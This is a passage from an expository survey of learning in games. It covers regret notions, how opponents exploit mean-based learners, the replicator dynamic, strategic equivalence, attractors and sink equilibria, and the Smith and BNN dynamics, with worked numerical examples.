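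The full lists of actions are always closed under better replies, and they may include dominated actions. Minimal closed lists, which contain no smaller closed ones, exclude dominated actions, but they can still be long. In rock-paper-scissors, every action is the best reply to another, so the only closed lists contain all three actions, and the theorem does not narrow down what the players will do. The theorem is also local, so we cannot use it to predict where players who start far from every small closed set will end up.

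### Exploiting a learner who follows past averages

Rules that quickly drop dominated actions can still be exploited. For example, an opponent who knows that a player uses exponential weights can take advantage of the delay before a change in payoffs affects the long-run averages.

The benchmark for exploitation is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a mixed strategy that the other player observes and best-responds to. An opponent can get about this much against a no-regret learner by playing the same mixed strategy in every round, because the learner eventually finds the best reply. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* whether the opponent can get more.

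They found that the answer is yes for learners they call mean-based, who almost never play an action whose past payoffs are clearly below the best. Exponential weights and many other standard no-regret rules are mean-based. In the following version of their game, the first number in each cell is the opponent's payoff and the second is the learner's:

| Opponent's action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
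| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom against Right. But if the learner expects Bottom more than half the time, its best reply is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If Top is at least as likely as Bottom, the opponent's expected payoff is at most 0 whatever the learner does. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now let the opponent play Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. The learner, to keep the arithmetic simple, always chooses the action with the highest total so far. The totals that each action would have earned are:

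| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left for the first 550 rounds. It then plays Right, which has the highest total payoff until Middle catches up at the end. The opponent earns nothing in the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the last 450, for an average of 0.9 per round. The learner earns 0 in total, as would the best fixed action, so its external regret is 0. A real mean-based learner would randomize and switch more gradually, but Deng and colleagues prove that the opponent can still get significantly more than the Stackelberg value.

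None of the learner's actions is strictly dominated in this game, so exploitation is a separate problem from the twins. The learner's mistake is playing Right for 450 rounds while the opponent always plays Bottom. Middle would have earned 1 in each of those rounds, so average swap regret is 0.45. A no-swap-regret learner keeps a separate record of the rounds in which they played Right. As Hartline explains, this record starts fresh when the learner switches to Right, and Middle soon looks better. The 500 rounds in which Middle would have done badly are in the record for Left.

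The general proof also groups the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner has almost no swap regret, then in every group that contains a substantial share of the rounds, their action is almost a best reply to the opponent's mixture in that group. The opponent could have committed to that mixture in advance, so they cannot earn much more than the Stackelberg value in any of these groups, or on average. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) adds that an opponent who faces a no-swap-regret learner can do almost as well as possible by playing close to the same Stackelberg strategy in every round.

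Having no external regret is sometimes enough to keep an opponent from beating the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues show this for constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It is also true when the learner has only two actions, because no-regret and no-swap-regret are then equivalent.

Even so, this protection can take many rounds to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which a learner who plays the wrong action loses a small amount δ, while the opponent gains 1. The Stackelberg value is 0, but an opponent can earn r/δ per round from a learner with average swap regret r, as long as r is at most δ. If δ is 0.01, a swap regret of 0.005 lets the opponent earn 0.5 per round. In games where players have private information or move in sequence, the learner needs a stronger guarantee than no-swap-regret.

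### Which learning rule should a player choose?

This doesn't mean that a player should always use a no-swap-regret rule. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) considers a learner who knows their own payoffs but not the opponent's. The learner commits to a rule, and the opponent sees it and responds to maximize their own long-run payoff. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well for the learner whatever the opponent's payoffs are, and substantially better for some of them.

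By this standard, exponential weights is a poor choice in some games because another rule dominates it, and the same is true of every other rule in a broad class of regularized learning rules. No rule dominates a no-swap-regret rule in any game. But there is still no single best choice, because infinitely many other rules are also undominated, and the rule that dominates exponential weights in a given game is often not a no-swap-regret rule.

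To prove these results, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a rule by its "menu", the set of long-run frequencies of action pairs that an opponent can bring about. In Deng and colleagues' game, the menu of the learner who follows past totals includes playing Left against Top half the time, Left against Bottom 5% of the time and Right against Bottom 45% of the time. That item is not on the menu of a no-swap-regret learner. All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu, and the menu of every other no-regret rule includes at least the items on it.

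A longer menu gives the opponent more ways to exploit the learner, but some of the extra items may benefit both players. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work on contracts in which both sides benefit when the learner uses a rule the other side can manipulate. A learner with a guess about the opponent's payoffs can start with the no-swap-regret menu and add items that would help if the guess is right. For no-regret menus with finitely many corners, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the rule stays undominated exactly when such additions do not change the set of outcomes that are worst for the learner.

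A mean-based learner can be harder to lead than a no-swap-regret learner when the opponent doesn't know the learner's payoffs. The opponent in Deng and colleagues' example knows them, but *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) considers one who has to discover the learner's best replies by experiment. After a long history, a mean-based learner responds only once new rounds have outweighed the old ones, so each experiment may have to be longer than the last by a constant factor. In some games, the opponent needs exponentially many rounds to find the Stackelberg strategy against a mean-based learner, but can find it efficiently against a no-swap-regret learner, who reacts much sooner.

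All these learners let the other player lead. In the game from Shoham and colleagues described earlier, the row player taught the column player to choose Right by repeatedly playing the dominated action Up. Schipper (2015) shows in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* why a learner has trouble resisting this. If the column player's rule is uncoupled, the column player cannot tell a teacher from a player for whom Up really is better. If the rule also leads to equilibrium in every game, it must lead to Right when Up is truly dominant, and a teacher can get the same response by imitating such a player.

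Schipper proves that if one player has adopted an uncoupled rule that reaches Nash equilibrium in every finite game, the other player has no incentive to adopt such a rule too. Averaged over all games, the other player would do better by teaching the opponent and securing at least the Stackelberg value. The same is true of uncoupled rules that lead to correlated equilibria, and the result still holds for two-player games with two actions each. Exceptions include games in which one outcome is best for everybody. No-swap-regret limits the teacher to the Stackelberg value but does not prevent teaching.

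Schipper also cites experiments with both kinds of teaching. In a 2012 study by Hyndman and colleagues, teaching sometimes helped the players reach equilibrium, while several earlier studies suggest that people also teach for their own advantage, in ways that lead play away from equilibrium. Such behavior can be natural even though the people doing it may have high regret.

### Too weak, too strong or the wrong kind of property

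External regret is too weak a criterion for a player who wants to avoid obvious mistakes. No-swap-regret fixes both faults described above, since it excludes twins in the long run and limits exploitation, but it puts little constraint on how play unfolds. Piliouras and colleagues construct games with six players and two actions each in which the replicator dynamic, from certain symmetric starting points, quickly eliminates swap regret while the players' strategies move chaotically.

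No-regret is also too strong a criterion for describing people, because it requires success against any opponent, including the kind that defeats regret matching and that people may never meet. A teacher also fails the test, by accepting regret now to earn more later. One could weaken the criterion to cover only opponents the player is likely to meet, but that would require knowing something about them.

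The more basic difficulty is that no-regret constrains a rule's results, not how the rule works. Fictitious play applies the same behavioral idea in discrete rounds and in continuous time, but with different results. In discrete rounds, it can leave players with regret forever, as in the earlier game with actions A and B, because an action that is a best reply at the start of a round may no longer be one by the end. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that in continuous time it is no-regret, whatever the opponent does. An action that is a best reply now remains one for at least a moment while the player uses it, so the largest regret at time t shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

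The player who follows a script and the player who uses unconditional regret matching have the same no-regret guarantee but nothing else in common. Ruling out the scripted player requires a condition on the steps of the rule, such as playing only actions with positive regret or favoring actions with higher scores. Boone and Mertikopoulos write that the guarantee alone may provide "the veneer of rational behavior but not the substance". The guarantee is valuable to a player who knows nothing about the opponent, but it is weak evidence that a rule is natural unless one can also explain what the player does in each round.

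## The replicator dynamic and invariance under strategically equivalent games

The replicator dynamic is a no-regret rule with steps that are easy to describe. Actions with above-average payoffs gain probability, and the others lose it. Taylor and Jonker introduced it in 1978 as a model of evolution, where the probabilities are the shares of different types in a population. It can also arise when people imitate one another. Its supporters also value it because the path of play depends only on what players gain by switching actions, so the path is the same in any two games with the same gains.

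### From multiplicative weights to the replicator equation

One can derive the replicator dynamic from exponential weights, which many authors call multiplicative weights. In each round, the player multiplies the probability xₖ of each action k by e^(ηpₖ), where pₖ is the action's payoff and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

new xₖ = xₖ e^(ηpₖ) / Σⱼ xⱼ e^(ηpⱼ)

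When η is small, e^(ηpₖ) is close to 1 + ηpₖ. The numerator is then about xₖ(1 + ηpₖ), and the denominator is about 1 + ηp̄, where p̄ = Σⱼ xⱼpⱼ is the player's average payoff. Dividing gives about xₖ[1 + η(pₖ − p̄)], so the probability changes by about ηxₖ(pₖ − p̄) in one round. If each round lasts η units of time, the rate of change is this amount divided by η. Letting η shrink to zero gives the replicator equation:

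ẋₖ = xₖ(pₖ − p̄)

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probability ½. Cooperation then earns 1.5 on average and defection 3, so the average payoff is 2.25. Under the replicator dynamic, the probability of cooperation changes at a rate of ½ × (1.5 − 2.25) = −0.375. With multiplicative weights and η = 0.1, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.4626 in one round. Dividing that change by η gives a rate of about −0.374 per unit of time.

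Dividing the equation by xₖ shows that log xₖ grows at the rate pₖ − p̄. The average payoff cancels when we compare two actions, so log(xₖ/xⱼ) grows at the rate pₖ − pⱼ. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, describe the same dynamic using a running score for each action, as in regularized learning.

The limit of small steps matters in practice because players who use multiplicative weights usually reduce the step size as they gain experience, so that their average regret vanishes. Biggar and Shames (2023) point out in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* that these players' behavior then approaches the replicator dynamic in the long run.

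### Bounded regret and endless cycles

The regret guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Since log xₖ grows at the rate pₖ − p̄, its total change from time 0 to time T is what action k would have earned minus what the player earned on average. This is the player's total regret for not having always played k:

regret for k = log xₖ(T) − log xₖ(0)

A probability is at most 1, so log xₖ(T) is at most 0, and the regret is at most −log xₖ(0). For a player who starts with equal probabilities on n actions, this bound is log n. With three actions, total regret never exceeds log 3, or about 1.1, however long the game lasts and whatever the opponents do.

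The same calculation works for any fixed mixed strategy y. Relative entropy, D(y‖x) = Σₖ yₖ log(yₖ/xₖ), measures how far the player's strategy x is from y, and is zero only when they are equal. Under the replicator dynamic, the regret at time T for not having always played y is D(y‖x(0)) − D(y‖x(T)), which is how much closer to y the player's strategy has moved.

When play proceeds in discrete rounds, the approximation in the derivation leaves an error proportional to η² in each round, where η is the step size. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, total regret is at most (log n)/η + ηT/8 for n actions and T rounds. A smaller step size reduces the second term but increases the first. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of √(T log n) for a suitable step size, which is about 105 for three actions and 10,000 rounds.

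A player with bounded regret need not settle on one strategy. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the opponent if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads with probability 0.5. Suppose the matcher starts by choosing heads with probability 0.8 and the opponent with probability 0.5. The opponent moves towards tails, which makes the matcher move towards tails too. By the time the matcher's probability of heads has fallen to 0.5, the opponent's has fallen to 0.2. The matcher continues to 0.2, the opponent turns back towards heads, and eventually both return to where they started.

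Measuring distance from equilibrium by relative entropy shows why the cycle never shrinks. In any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, the first player's equilibrium strategy earns the equilibrium payoff v against anything the opponent does. The distance from that strategy to the first player's current one therefore grows at a rate equal to the player's current payoff minus v, so the player moves away from equilibrium while earning more than v. The second player's distance changes at the opposite rate, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The sum of the two distances therefore stays constant, and players who start away from the equilibrium can never converge to it.

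In the example, the constant sum means that x(1 − x) × y(1 − y) always equals 0.04, where x and y are the two players' probabilities of playing heads. The matcher's total regret never exceeds log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Each player's strategy averages ½ over a cycle, so the time averages approach the equilibrium even though the strategies do not.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) extends this result to continuous-time regularized learning. In zero-sum games, from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it started infinitely often, even if the players use different penalties.

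Requiring players to have no regret in a stronger sense would not rule out these cycles. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* (Piliouras, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) considers "strong swap regret", which allows a different replacement for every mixed strategy the player has used, such as "tails whenever I was playing heads with probability 0.7". The paper proves that if both players follow the replicator dynamic, average strong swap regret vanishes in almost all two-player games with two actions each. In matching pennies, the matcher passes through each intermediate mixture twice per cycle. For example, when the matcher plays heads with probability 0.5, the opponent plays heads with probability 0.2 on one pass and 0.8 on the other. These average 0.5, so no replacement for that mixture would have earned more.

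### Changes in payoffs that leave the path alone

Two games are strategically equivalent if each player's payoffs in the two games differ by an amount that depends only on the other players' actions. If a player's payoff in one game is u(a, b), where a is the player's own action and b is the others' actions, then the payoff in the other game is u(a, b) + d(b). Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, trace the idea to Moulin and Vial (1978), and other authors cite Monderer and Shapley's 1996 paper on potential games.

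Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma receives an extra 10 whenever the other player defects:

| Own action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 10 |
| Defect | 5 | 11 |

Mutual defection now gives both players 11, the highest payoff in the game, so the dilemma has disappeared. But defecting still earns a player 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator, and 1 more against a defector. If both players cooperate with probability ½, cooperation earns 6.5, defection earns 8 and the average is 7.25. The probability of cooperation changes at a rate of ½ × (6.5 − 7.25) = −0.375, as in the original game. In both games, this probability takes about 4.06 units of time to fall from 50% to 1%. During that time the average payoff falls from 2.25 to 1.03 in the original game and rises from 7.25 to 10.93 in the altered one.

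Regret does not change either, because d(b) cancels out of every difference u(k, b) − u(a, b). So, like regret matching, any rule that depends on payoffs only through external or swap regret is unchanged.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) uses this cancellation to separate the non-strategic part of a game from the strategic part. The non-strategic part is each player's average payoff over their own actions, calculated for each combination of the others' actions. The strategic part is what remains after subtracting these averages. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the average is 4 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector. Subtracting it leaves cooperation with −1 against a cooperator and −0.5 against a defector, and defection with 1 and 0.5. In the strategic part alone, mutual defection therefore gives each player 0.5, while mutual cooperation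 gives each −1. Mutual defection is worse for both players in the full game only because of the non-strategic part, which the replicator dynamic ignores.

Candogan and colleagues divide the strategic part further, into a potential part and a harmonic part. In a potential game, whenever one player alone switches actions, a single function of everyone's actions changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff, as if all players were pursuing a common goal. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, and its function equals 0 if nobody defects, 2 if one player does and 3 if both do. Harmonic games, such as matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, capture conflict, and all of them have an equilibrium in which each player chooses among their actions with equal probability. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the same three-way decomposition to study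 when learning converges.

### The unit of payoff

Multiplying payoffs by a positive number also leaves equilibria unchanged, but the effect on learning depends on whether all players have the same multiplier. In their paper on the paradoxes of equilibrium, Piliouras and colleagues distinguish three relations:

| Relation | Permitted changes to payoffs | Path of the replicator dynamic |
|---|---|---|
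| Strategic equivalence | Add an amount that depends only on the others' actions | Same path at the same speed |
| Dynamic equivalence | Also multiply all players' payoffs by one positive factor | Same path at a different speed |
| Game-theoretic equivalence | Also multiply each player's payoffs by a separate positive factor | Path can change |

The names vary between authors, and Biggar and Shames use "strategic equivalence" for the relation that allows separate factors.

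Multiplying all players' payoffs by the same positive factor changes how fast they move but not the path they follow. If the factors differ, some players speed up more than others, which can change their path. Masuda (2013), in *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals*, notes that in a model of two groups with different payoffs, the path stays the same only if both groups have the same factor.

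In matching pennies, doubling only the matcher's payoffs leaves the equilibrium at ½ for both players but changes the quantity that stays constant to x(1 − x) × [y(1 − y)]². From the same start as before, the matcher still moves between 0.2 and 0.8, but the opponent now moves only between 0.28 and 0.72, because the matcher reacts twice as strongly and the opponent turns back sooner.

In standard utility theory, each player's payoffs have an arbitrary zero and unit, so doubling one player's payoffs should not matter. Under the replicator dynamic, the size of the payoffs also determines how fast the player learns, which is awkward for a model of rational players. A modeler can specify a separate learning speed for each player, but must then base it on something other than the player's preferences.

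### Copies of the same action

Adding a second copy of an existing action shouldn't matter either, since it doesn't let the player do anything new. *Decomposition of games* (Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues, 2019) treats duplicated actions and rescaled payoffs as strategically unimportant, and shows that Candogan and colleagues' decomposition is sensitive to both.

Matching pennies is purely harmonic, but giving the matcher a second copy of tails adds a potential part and a non-strategic part. Against heads, for example, the matcher's payoffs become 1, −1 and −1, which average −1/3 instead of 0. Abdou and colleagues solve this problem by attaching weights to actions, so that two copies can share the weight of the original. Treating the harmonic share of a game as a measure of conflict therefore requires care, because that share depends on how the modeler lists the actions.

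The replicator dynamic is invariant to duplication if the copies' starting probabilities add up to the original's. Two copies of A always have the same payoff, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. Adding their equations shows that their combined probability changes exactly as A's did before duplication. But a player who starts with equal probabilities on all actions would put ⅔ on the copies of A and ⅓ on B, instead of ½ on A and ½ on B. Duplication also increases the number of actions, n, and so the log n bound on regret.

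Unconditional regret matching fails this test wherever the player starts. In the earlier example, with regrets of 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, the player chooses C with probability ¼. If C has a copy with the same regret, the player chooses C or its copy with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Gradient play also fails. When A's payoff is 1 and B's is 0, the probability of A rises at a rate of ½, A's payoff minus the unweighted average of the two payoffs. With two copies of A, the average is ⅔, so the probability of each copy rises at a rate of ⅓ and their combined probability rises at ⅔.

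Under smooth fictitious play, duplicating an option changes the choice probabilities, a problem economists know from models of transport choice. If a commuter chooses with probabilities proportional to e raised to the payoff, and a car and a red bus are equally good, the commuter takes each with probability ½. Painting half the buses blue creates another option and raises the probability of taking a bus to ⅔.

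| Rule | Bonus that depends on others' actions | Separate factor for each player | Duplicated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator dynamic | Same path | Path can change | Same path if copies share the starting probability |
| Fictitious play | Same path | Same path | Same path if copies share the initial beliefs |
| Unconditional regret matching | Same path | Same path | Path can change |
| Gradient play | Same path | Path can change | Path can change |

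Fictitious play satisfies the invariances best of the rules compared here, because a player's best replies do not change when payoffs are rescaled, when the player receives a bonus that does not depend on their own action, or when an action is duplicated. In discrete rounds, however, a player who uses it can have average regret that never vanishes. The invariances therefore do not single out the replicator dynamic, and satisfying them does not show that a rule performs well.

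### When players see only realized payoffs

An older version of the replicator dynamic, for discrete generations, is not invariant even to bonuses. It multiplies each action's share by that action's payoff and divides by the average payoff. In the original prisoner's dilemma, one step takes cooperation's share from ½ to ½ × 1.5/2.25, or about 0.33. With the bonus of 10 for the other player's defection, the share falls only to ½ × 6.5/7.25, or about 0.45. A large bonus slows the change because it brings the ratio of the payoffs closer to 1.

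If a player using multiplicative weights sees only the payoff of the chosen action, the player estimates that action's payoff by dividing the observed payoff by the probability of choosing the action, as before, and uses 0 as the estimate for the other action. Invariance then holds only on average, as it does for the version of regret matching for such players.

Suppose the player chooses each action with probability ½ in the prisoner's dilemma, with η = 0.1, and the other player defects. If the player cooperates without the bonus, the payoff is 0 and the probabilities stay the same. With the bonus, the payoff is 10, which the correction doubles to 20. The player then multiplies the weight on cooperation by e², and the probability of cooperating rises to 0.88. If the player defects instead, the probability of defecting rises to 0.90 with the bonus and to 0.55 without it.

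On average, the logarithm of the ratio of cooperation to defection falls by 0.1 in both games, but the bonus makes individual steps far larger. A smaller step size reduces this problem but slows learning.

### Should a learning rule ignore these changes?

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, note that the replicator dynamic is unaffected by adding constants to players' payoffs and "qualitatively" unaffected by positive scaling. They call these properties "*sine qua non* in economic modeling". Utility theory supports them, since the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary and a model's predictions should not depend on them. But this argument covers only a constant that is the same in every outcome. It does not cover the bonus in the prisoner's dilemma, which depends on what the other player does and really changes the player's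 situation.

The argument for invariance to bonuses of this kind is that, as noted earlier, the player cannot affect them, so they give the player no reason to choose one action over another.

Another argument concerns what an observer can learn about the players' payoffs. Zhang and colleagues study a principal who doesn't know these payoffs but can watch the players, send them signals and pay them for their actions. With a single player, the principal looks for payments that exactly cancel the differences between the actions' payoffs. Assuming only that players have no regret, the principal can learn the payoffs to any desired precision in a number of rounds that is polynomial in the number of action combinations. But the principal learns them only up to strategic equivalence, because typical no-regret rules produce the same behavior in equivalent games. If players learn in this way, a theory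 of their behavior does not need the non-strategic part of the payoffs.

The main objection is that equivalent games can differ greatly in how good their outcomes are. Biggar and Shames show that for any combination of actions, some strategically equivalent game makes it the best outcome for the players in total. The construction gives each of two players a large bonus whenever all the other players play their part in that combination. Such bonuses also change measures of efficiency, such as the ratio of the best total payoff to the total in equilibrium. This ratio is 3 in the original prisoner's dilemma. It becomes 13 if each player gets a bonus of 10 when the other cooperates, and 1 if each gets the same bonus when the other defects. Piliouras and colleagues prove that in some simple congestion games with positive, increasing costs, such ratios can be arbitrarily large because of terms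 that have no effect on learning.

People may care about these differences. Even if payoffs already include everything a player cares about, such as concern for others, they don't determine how the player learns. Someone who earns 11 might be content and stop experimenting, while someone who earns 1 keeps looking for something better, even though both would gain equally by switching. Experiments with shifted payoffs can test whether people do this.

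The objection is stronger in repeated games, where a player cannot influence the other player's current action but may influence later ones. In the original prisoner's dilemma, two players who use tit-for-tat earn 3 per round instead of 1. In the altered game, they still earn 3 with tit-for-tat, but would earn 11 if both always defected. A player who looks ahead must therefore distinguish between two games that are equivalent for a single round. Invariance is a reasonable requirement for players who consider only current payoffs, but not for players who could influence each other's later actions.

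### Stable mixed equilibria and collective rationality

In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma give a result on learning that does concern players' joint interests, and they state its conclusion in terms of strategic equivalence. They ask which equilibria remain stable when players move in directions that improve their own payoffs but don't know how the others learn. They study equilibria in which players use all their actions, and later extend the results to some other equilibria.

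Near such an equilibrium, a matrix J describes how each player's incentives change when the others change their strategies. To represent different ways of improving one's payoff, So and Ma multiply J by a second matrix with a separate block for each player. An equilibrium is *uniformly stable* if all eigenvalues of the product are purely imaginary for every permitted choice of blocks. Players near it then tend to circle it instead of moving directly away. No stronger form of stability is possible for all these dynamics. A player's incentives do not depend on their own mixture, so the eigenvalues sum to zero. If one had a negative real part, which moves play towards the equilibrium, another would need a positive real part, which moves play away.

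The main theorem covers equilibria for which the condition also holds at all nearby strategies. Up to strategic equivalence, any such equilibrium is locally weakly Pareto optimal, meaning no nearby combination of strategies makes every player strictly better off.

Let s and t be the amounts by which two players' probabilities of heads exceed ½. In a coordination game where both earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, each gains 2st relative to the mixed equilibrium, so both benefit when they favor the same side. As one player shifts toward that side, the other gains more by doing the same, so the equilibrium is unstable. In matching pennies, one player gains 4st and the other loses 4st, so they cannot both benefit, and play circles the equilibrium.

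So and Ma compare the result to Adam Smith's invisible hand, but the qualification about strategic equivalence matters. Suppose each player in matching pennies gets a bonus of 10 whenever the other chooses heads. In equilibrium, each player still chooses heads with probability ½ and earns 5, and the equilibrium is as stable as before. If both always chose heads, they would earn 11 and 9, so the stable equilibrium is worse for both in the payoffs they actually receive. The theorem rules out a joint improvement only in the part of the payoffs that drives their learning.

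So and Ma also prove that players can approach these equilibria if they move gradually towards a smoothed best reply, which puts some probability on every action. With small enough steps, play converges to a point near the equilibrium, and less smoothing brings that point closer. If an equilibrium is not uniformly stable, some rules of this kind fail to converge no matter how small the steps are. The theorem doesn't cover strict equilibria such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which can be stable and bad for everyone.

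### Attractors as the outcomes of a game

Because the replicator dynamic often fails to reach an equilibrium, some of its supporters propose to redefine what counts as an outcome. Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed in 2019 that the outcomes of a game are the attractors of the learning dynamic. An attractor is a set of strategy profiles that draws in play from all nearby starting points and contains no smaller set that does so. The "meaning" of a game is then the function from the probabilities of starting points to the probabilities of ending at each attractor. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only attractor is mutual defection. In matching pennies, it is the whole set of strategy profiles, because play can circle at any distance from the equilibrium.

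Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested using the preference graph to find attractors without solving the replicator equation. Its nodes are the combinations of the players' actions. An arrow joins two combinations that differ in one player's action and points to the one that player prefers. In the prisoner's dilemma, all paths lead to mutual defection, while in matching pennies the arrows form a cycle through all four combinations.

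A *sink equilibrium* is a group of combinations where you can get from any one to any other by following arrows, and no arrow leads out of the group. Every game has at least one, and a computer can find them in time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table. Giving a player a bonus that depends only on the other players' actions doesn't change the arrows, and neither does measuring each player's payoffs in different units.

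In two-player zero-sum games, the graph alone determines the attractor. Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that each such game has exactly one attractor, which consists of all the mixtures that use only combinations from the sink equilibrium. In one of their examples, changing a single payoff from 3 to 4 changes which actions the players use in the Nash equilibrium, but not the graph's arrows or the attractor.

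Researchers had conjectured that every game has one attractor for each sink equilibrium, but Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved this in 2025. Every attractor does contain at least one sink equilibrium, so a game has only finitely many attractors.

In one part of the three-player example, each player chooses 0 or 1. A player does better with 1 if the other two have made the same choice, and with 0 if they have made different choices. Suppose all three start at 0. Each would gain by switching to 1, but once one has switched, the other two no longer want to. The players therefore can't all reach 1 by switching one at a time if each switch must benefit the player making it.

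The replicator dynamic lets all three players move at once. If they all choose 1 with the same probability w, the equation becomes:

ẇ = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)²

The right-hand side is never negative, so w rises from just above 0 towards ½, and from just above ½ towards 1. An attractor must draw in play from all nearby points, so any attractor that contains the combination of three 0s must also contain the point at ½, and therefore the combination of three 1s. In the full game, these two combinations belong to different sink equilibria, so a single attractor contains both equilibria. Biggar and Papadimitriou also construct a two-player counterexample, in which the path passes through several resting points.

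They then give a sufficient condition for the simple description to work in two-player games. It applies to parts of the game where each player has two actions and exactly three of the four combinations belong to the sink equilibrium. The players' incentives must, on balance, point towards the combination opposite the missing one. The condition compares one player's gains with the other's, so rescaling one player's payoffs can change whether it holds. The attractor need not change when this happens, because the condition is not necessary.

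In their 2026 paper, Biggar and Papadimitriou show that a sink equilibrium that is a simple cycle is an attractor whatever the sizes of the gains. This result covers a three-action game that Shapley published in 1964 to show that fictitious play need not converge. They also give a polynomial-time test of whether a given cycle is stable, and prove that the answer is the same for the replicator dynamic and continuous-time fictitious play. Neither paper gives an efficient method for finding all the attractors of an arbitrary two-player game.

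## Rules that move toward better-paying actions: the Smith and Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics

A player who uses regret matching switches from the last action to another in proportion to how much better the other would have done in the past. Under the Smith dynamic, which M. J. Smith proposed in 1984 in work on road traffic, the player switches in proportion to how much higher the other action's payoff is now. This rule is at least as easy to explain as regret matching, and it always moves a player in a direction that would raise their payoff if nobody else moved. But it lacks the no-regret property, and a player who follows it can keep using a strictly dominated action forever.

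### From one agent's switches to an equation

Game theorists usually derive such rules from a large population in which each agent has a current action and reconsiders it at random times. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, describes the agents' behavior with a revision protocol, which gives the rate ρᵢⱼ at which agents using action i switch to action j. This rate can depend on the current payoffs and on the share of the population using each action. If xᵢ is the share using action i, then

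ẋᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ

The first sum counts arrivals at action i, and the second counts departures. Individual switches are random, but in a large enough population the randomness nearly averages out, so the shares very probably stay close to the solution of the equation over any fixed stretch of time.

Three protocols lead to three well-known dynamics. Here [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and p̄ is the average payoff in the population.

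| Dynamic | What an agent does on reconsidering | Rate of switching from i to j |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Looks at a random agent and may copy them if they earn more | xⱼ[pⱼ − pᵢ]₊ |
| Smith | Picks an action from the list and may switch if it pays more than the current one | [pⱼ − pᵢ]₊ |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) | Picks an action from the list and may switch if it pays more than the population's average | [pⱼ − p̄]₊ |

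The imitation protocol in the first row comes from Helbing (1992) and Schlag (1998). Putting it into the equation gives

ẋᵢ = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ([pᵢ − pⱼ]₊ − [pⱼ − pᵢ]₊) = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(pᵢ − pⱼ) = xᵢ(pᵢ − p̄),

which is the replicator dynamic. Brown and von Neumann introduced the BNN dynamic in 1950 for symmetric zero-sum games, and Nash used a version in discrete time to prove that equilibria exist.

Sandholm gives two other protocols that lead to the replicator equation. In one, agents look only at their own payoff, and the less they earn, the more readily they copy a randomly chosen agent. In the other, they look only at the payoff of the agent they might copy, and the higher it is, the more readily they copy. So even a rule with a clear behavioral story may have several such stories, and we could not tell them apart from data on population shares alone.

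Börgers and Sarin showed that the replicator dynamic can also describe a single player who learns by trial and error. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, credit them with helping to shift attention from inheritance to reinforcement learning. In one reinforcement rule, the player chooses an action, receives a payoff between 0 and 1, and raises the action's probability by a fraction of its distance from 1, with the fraction proportional to the payoff. Suppose A pays 0.8, B pays 0.4, the player chooses each with probability ½, and the fraction is a tenth of the payoff. Choosing A raises its probability by 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, and choosing B lowers A's probability by 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. On average, A's probability rises by 0.01, a tenth of the replicator's rate, ½ × (0.8 − 0.6). The player does not need to know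 what the other action would have earned, or to observe anyone else.

A third reading treats the probabilities as beliefs. Each action stands for a hypothesis about the opponent, and its payoff against an opponent's action is the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gives to that action, plus a bonus that is the same for all the player's own actions. The replicator equation then describes Bayesian updating. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this reading is impossible if the player has a dominant action. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so its hypothesis would have to give both of the opponent's actions a higher probability than cooperation's hypothesis does. This is impossible because each hypothesis's probabilities add up to 1.

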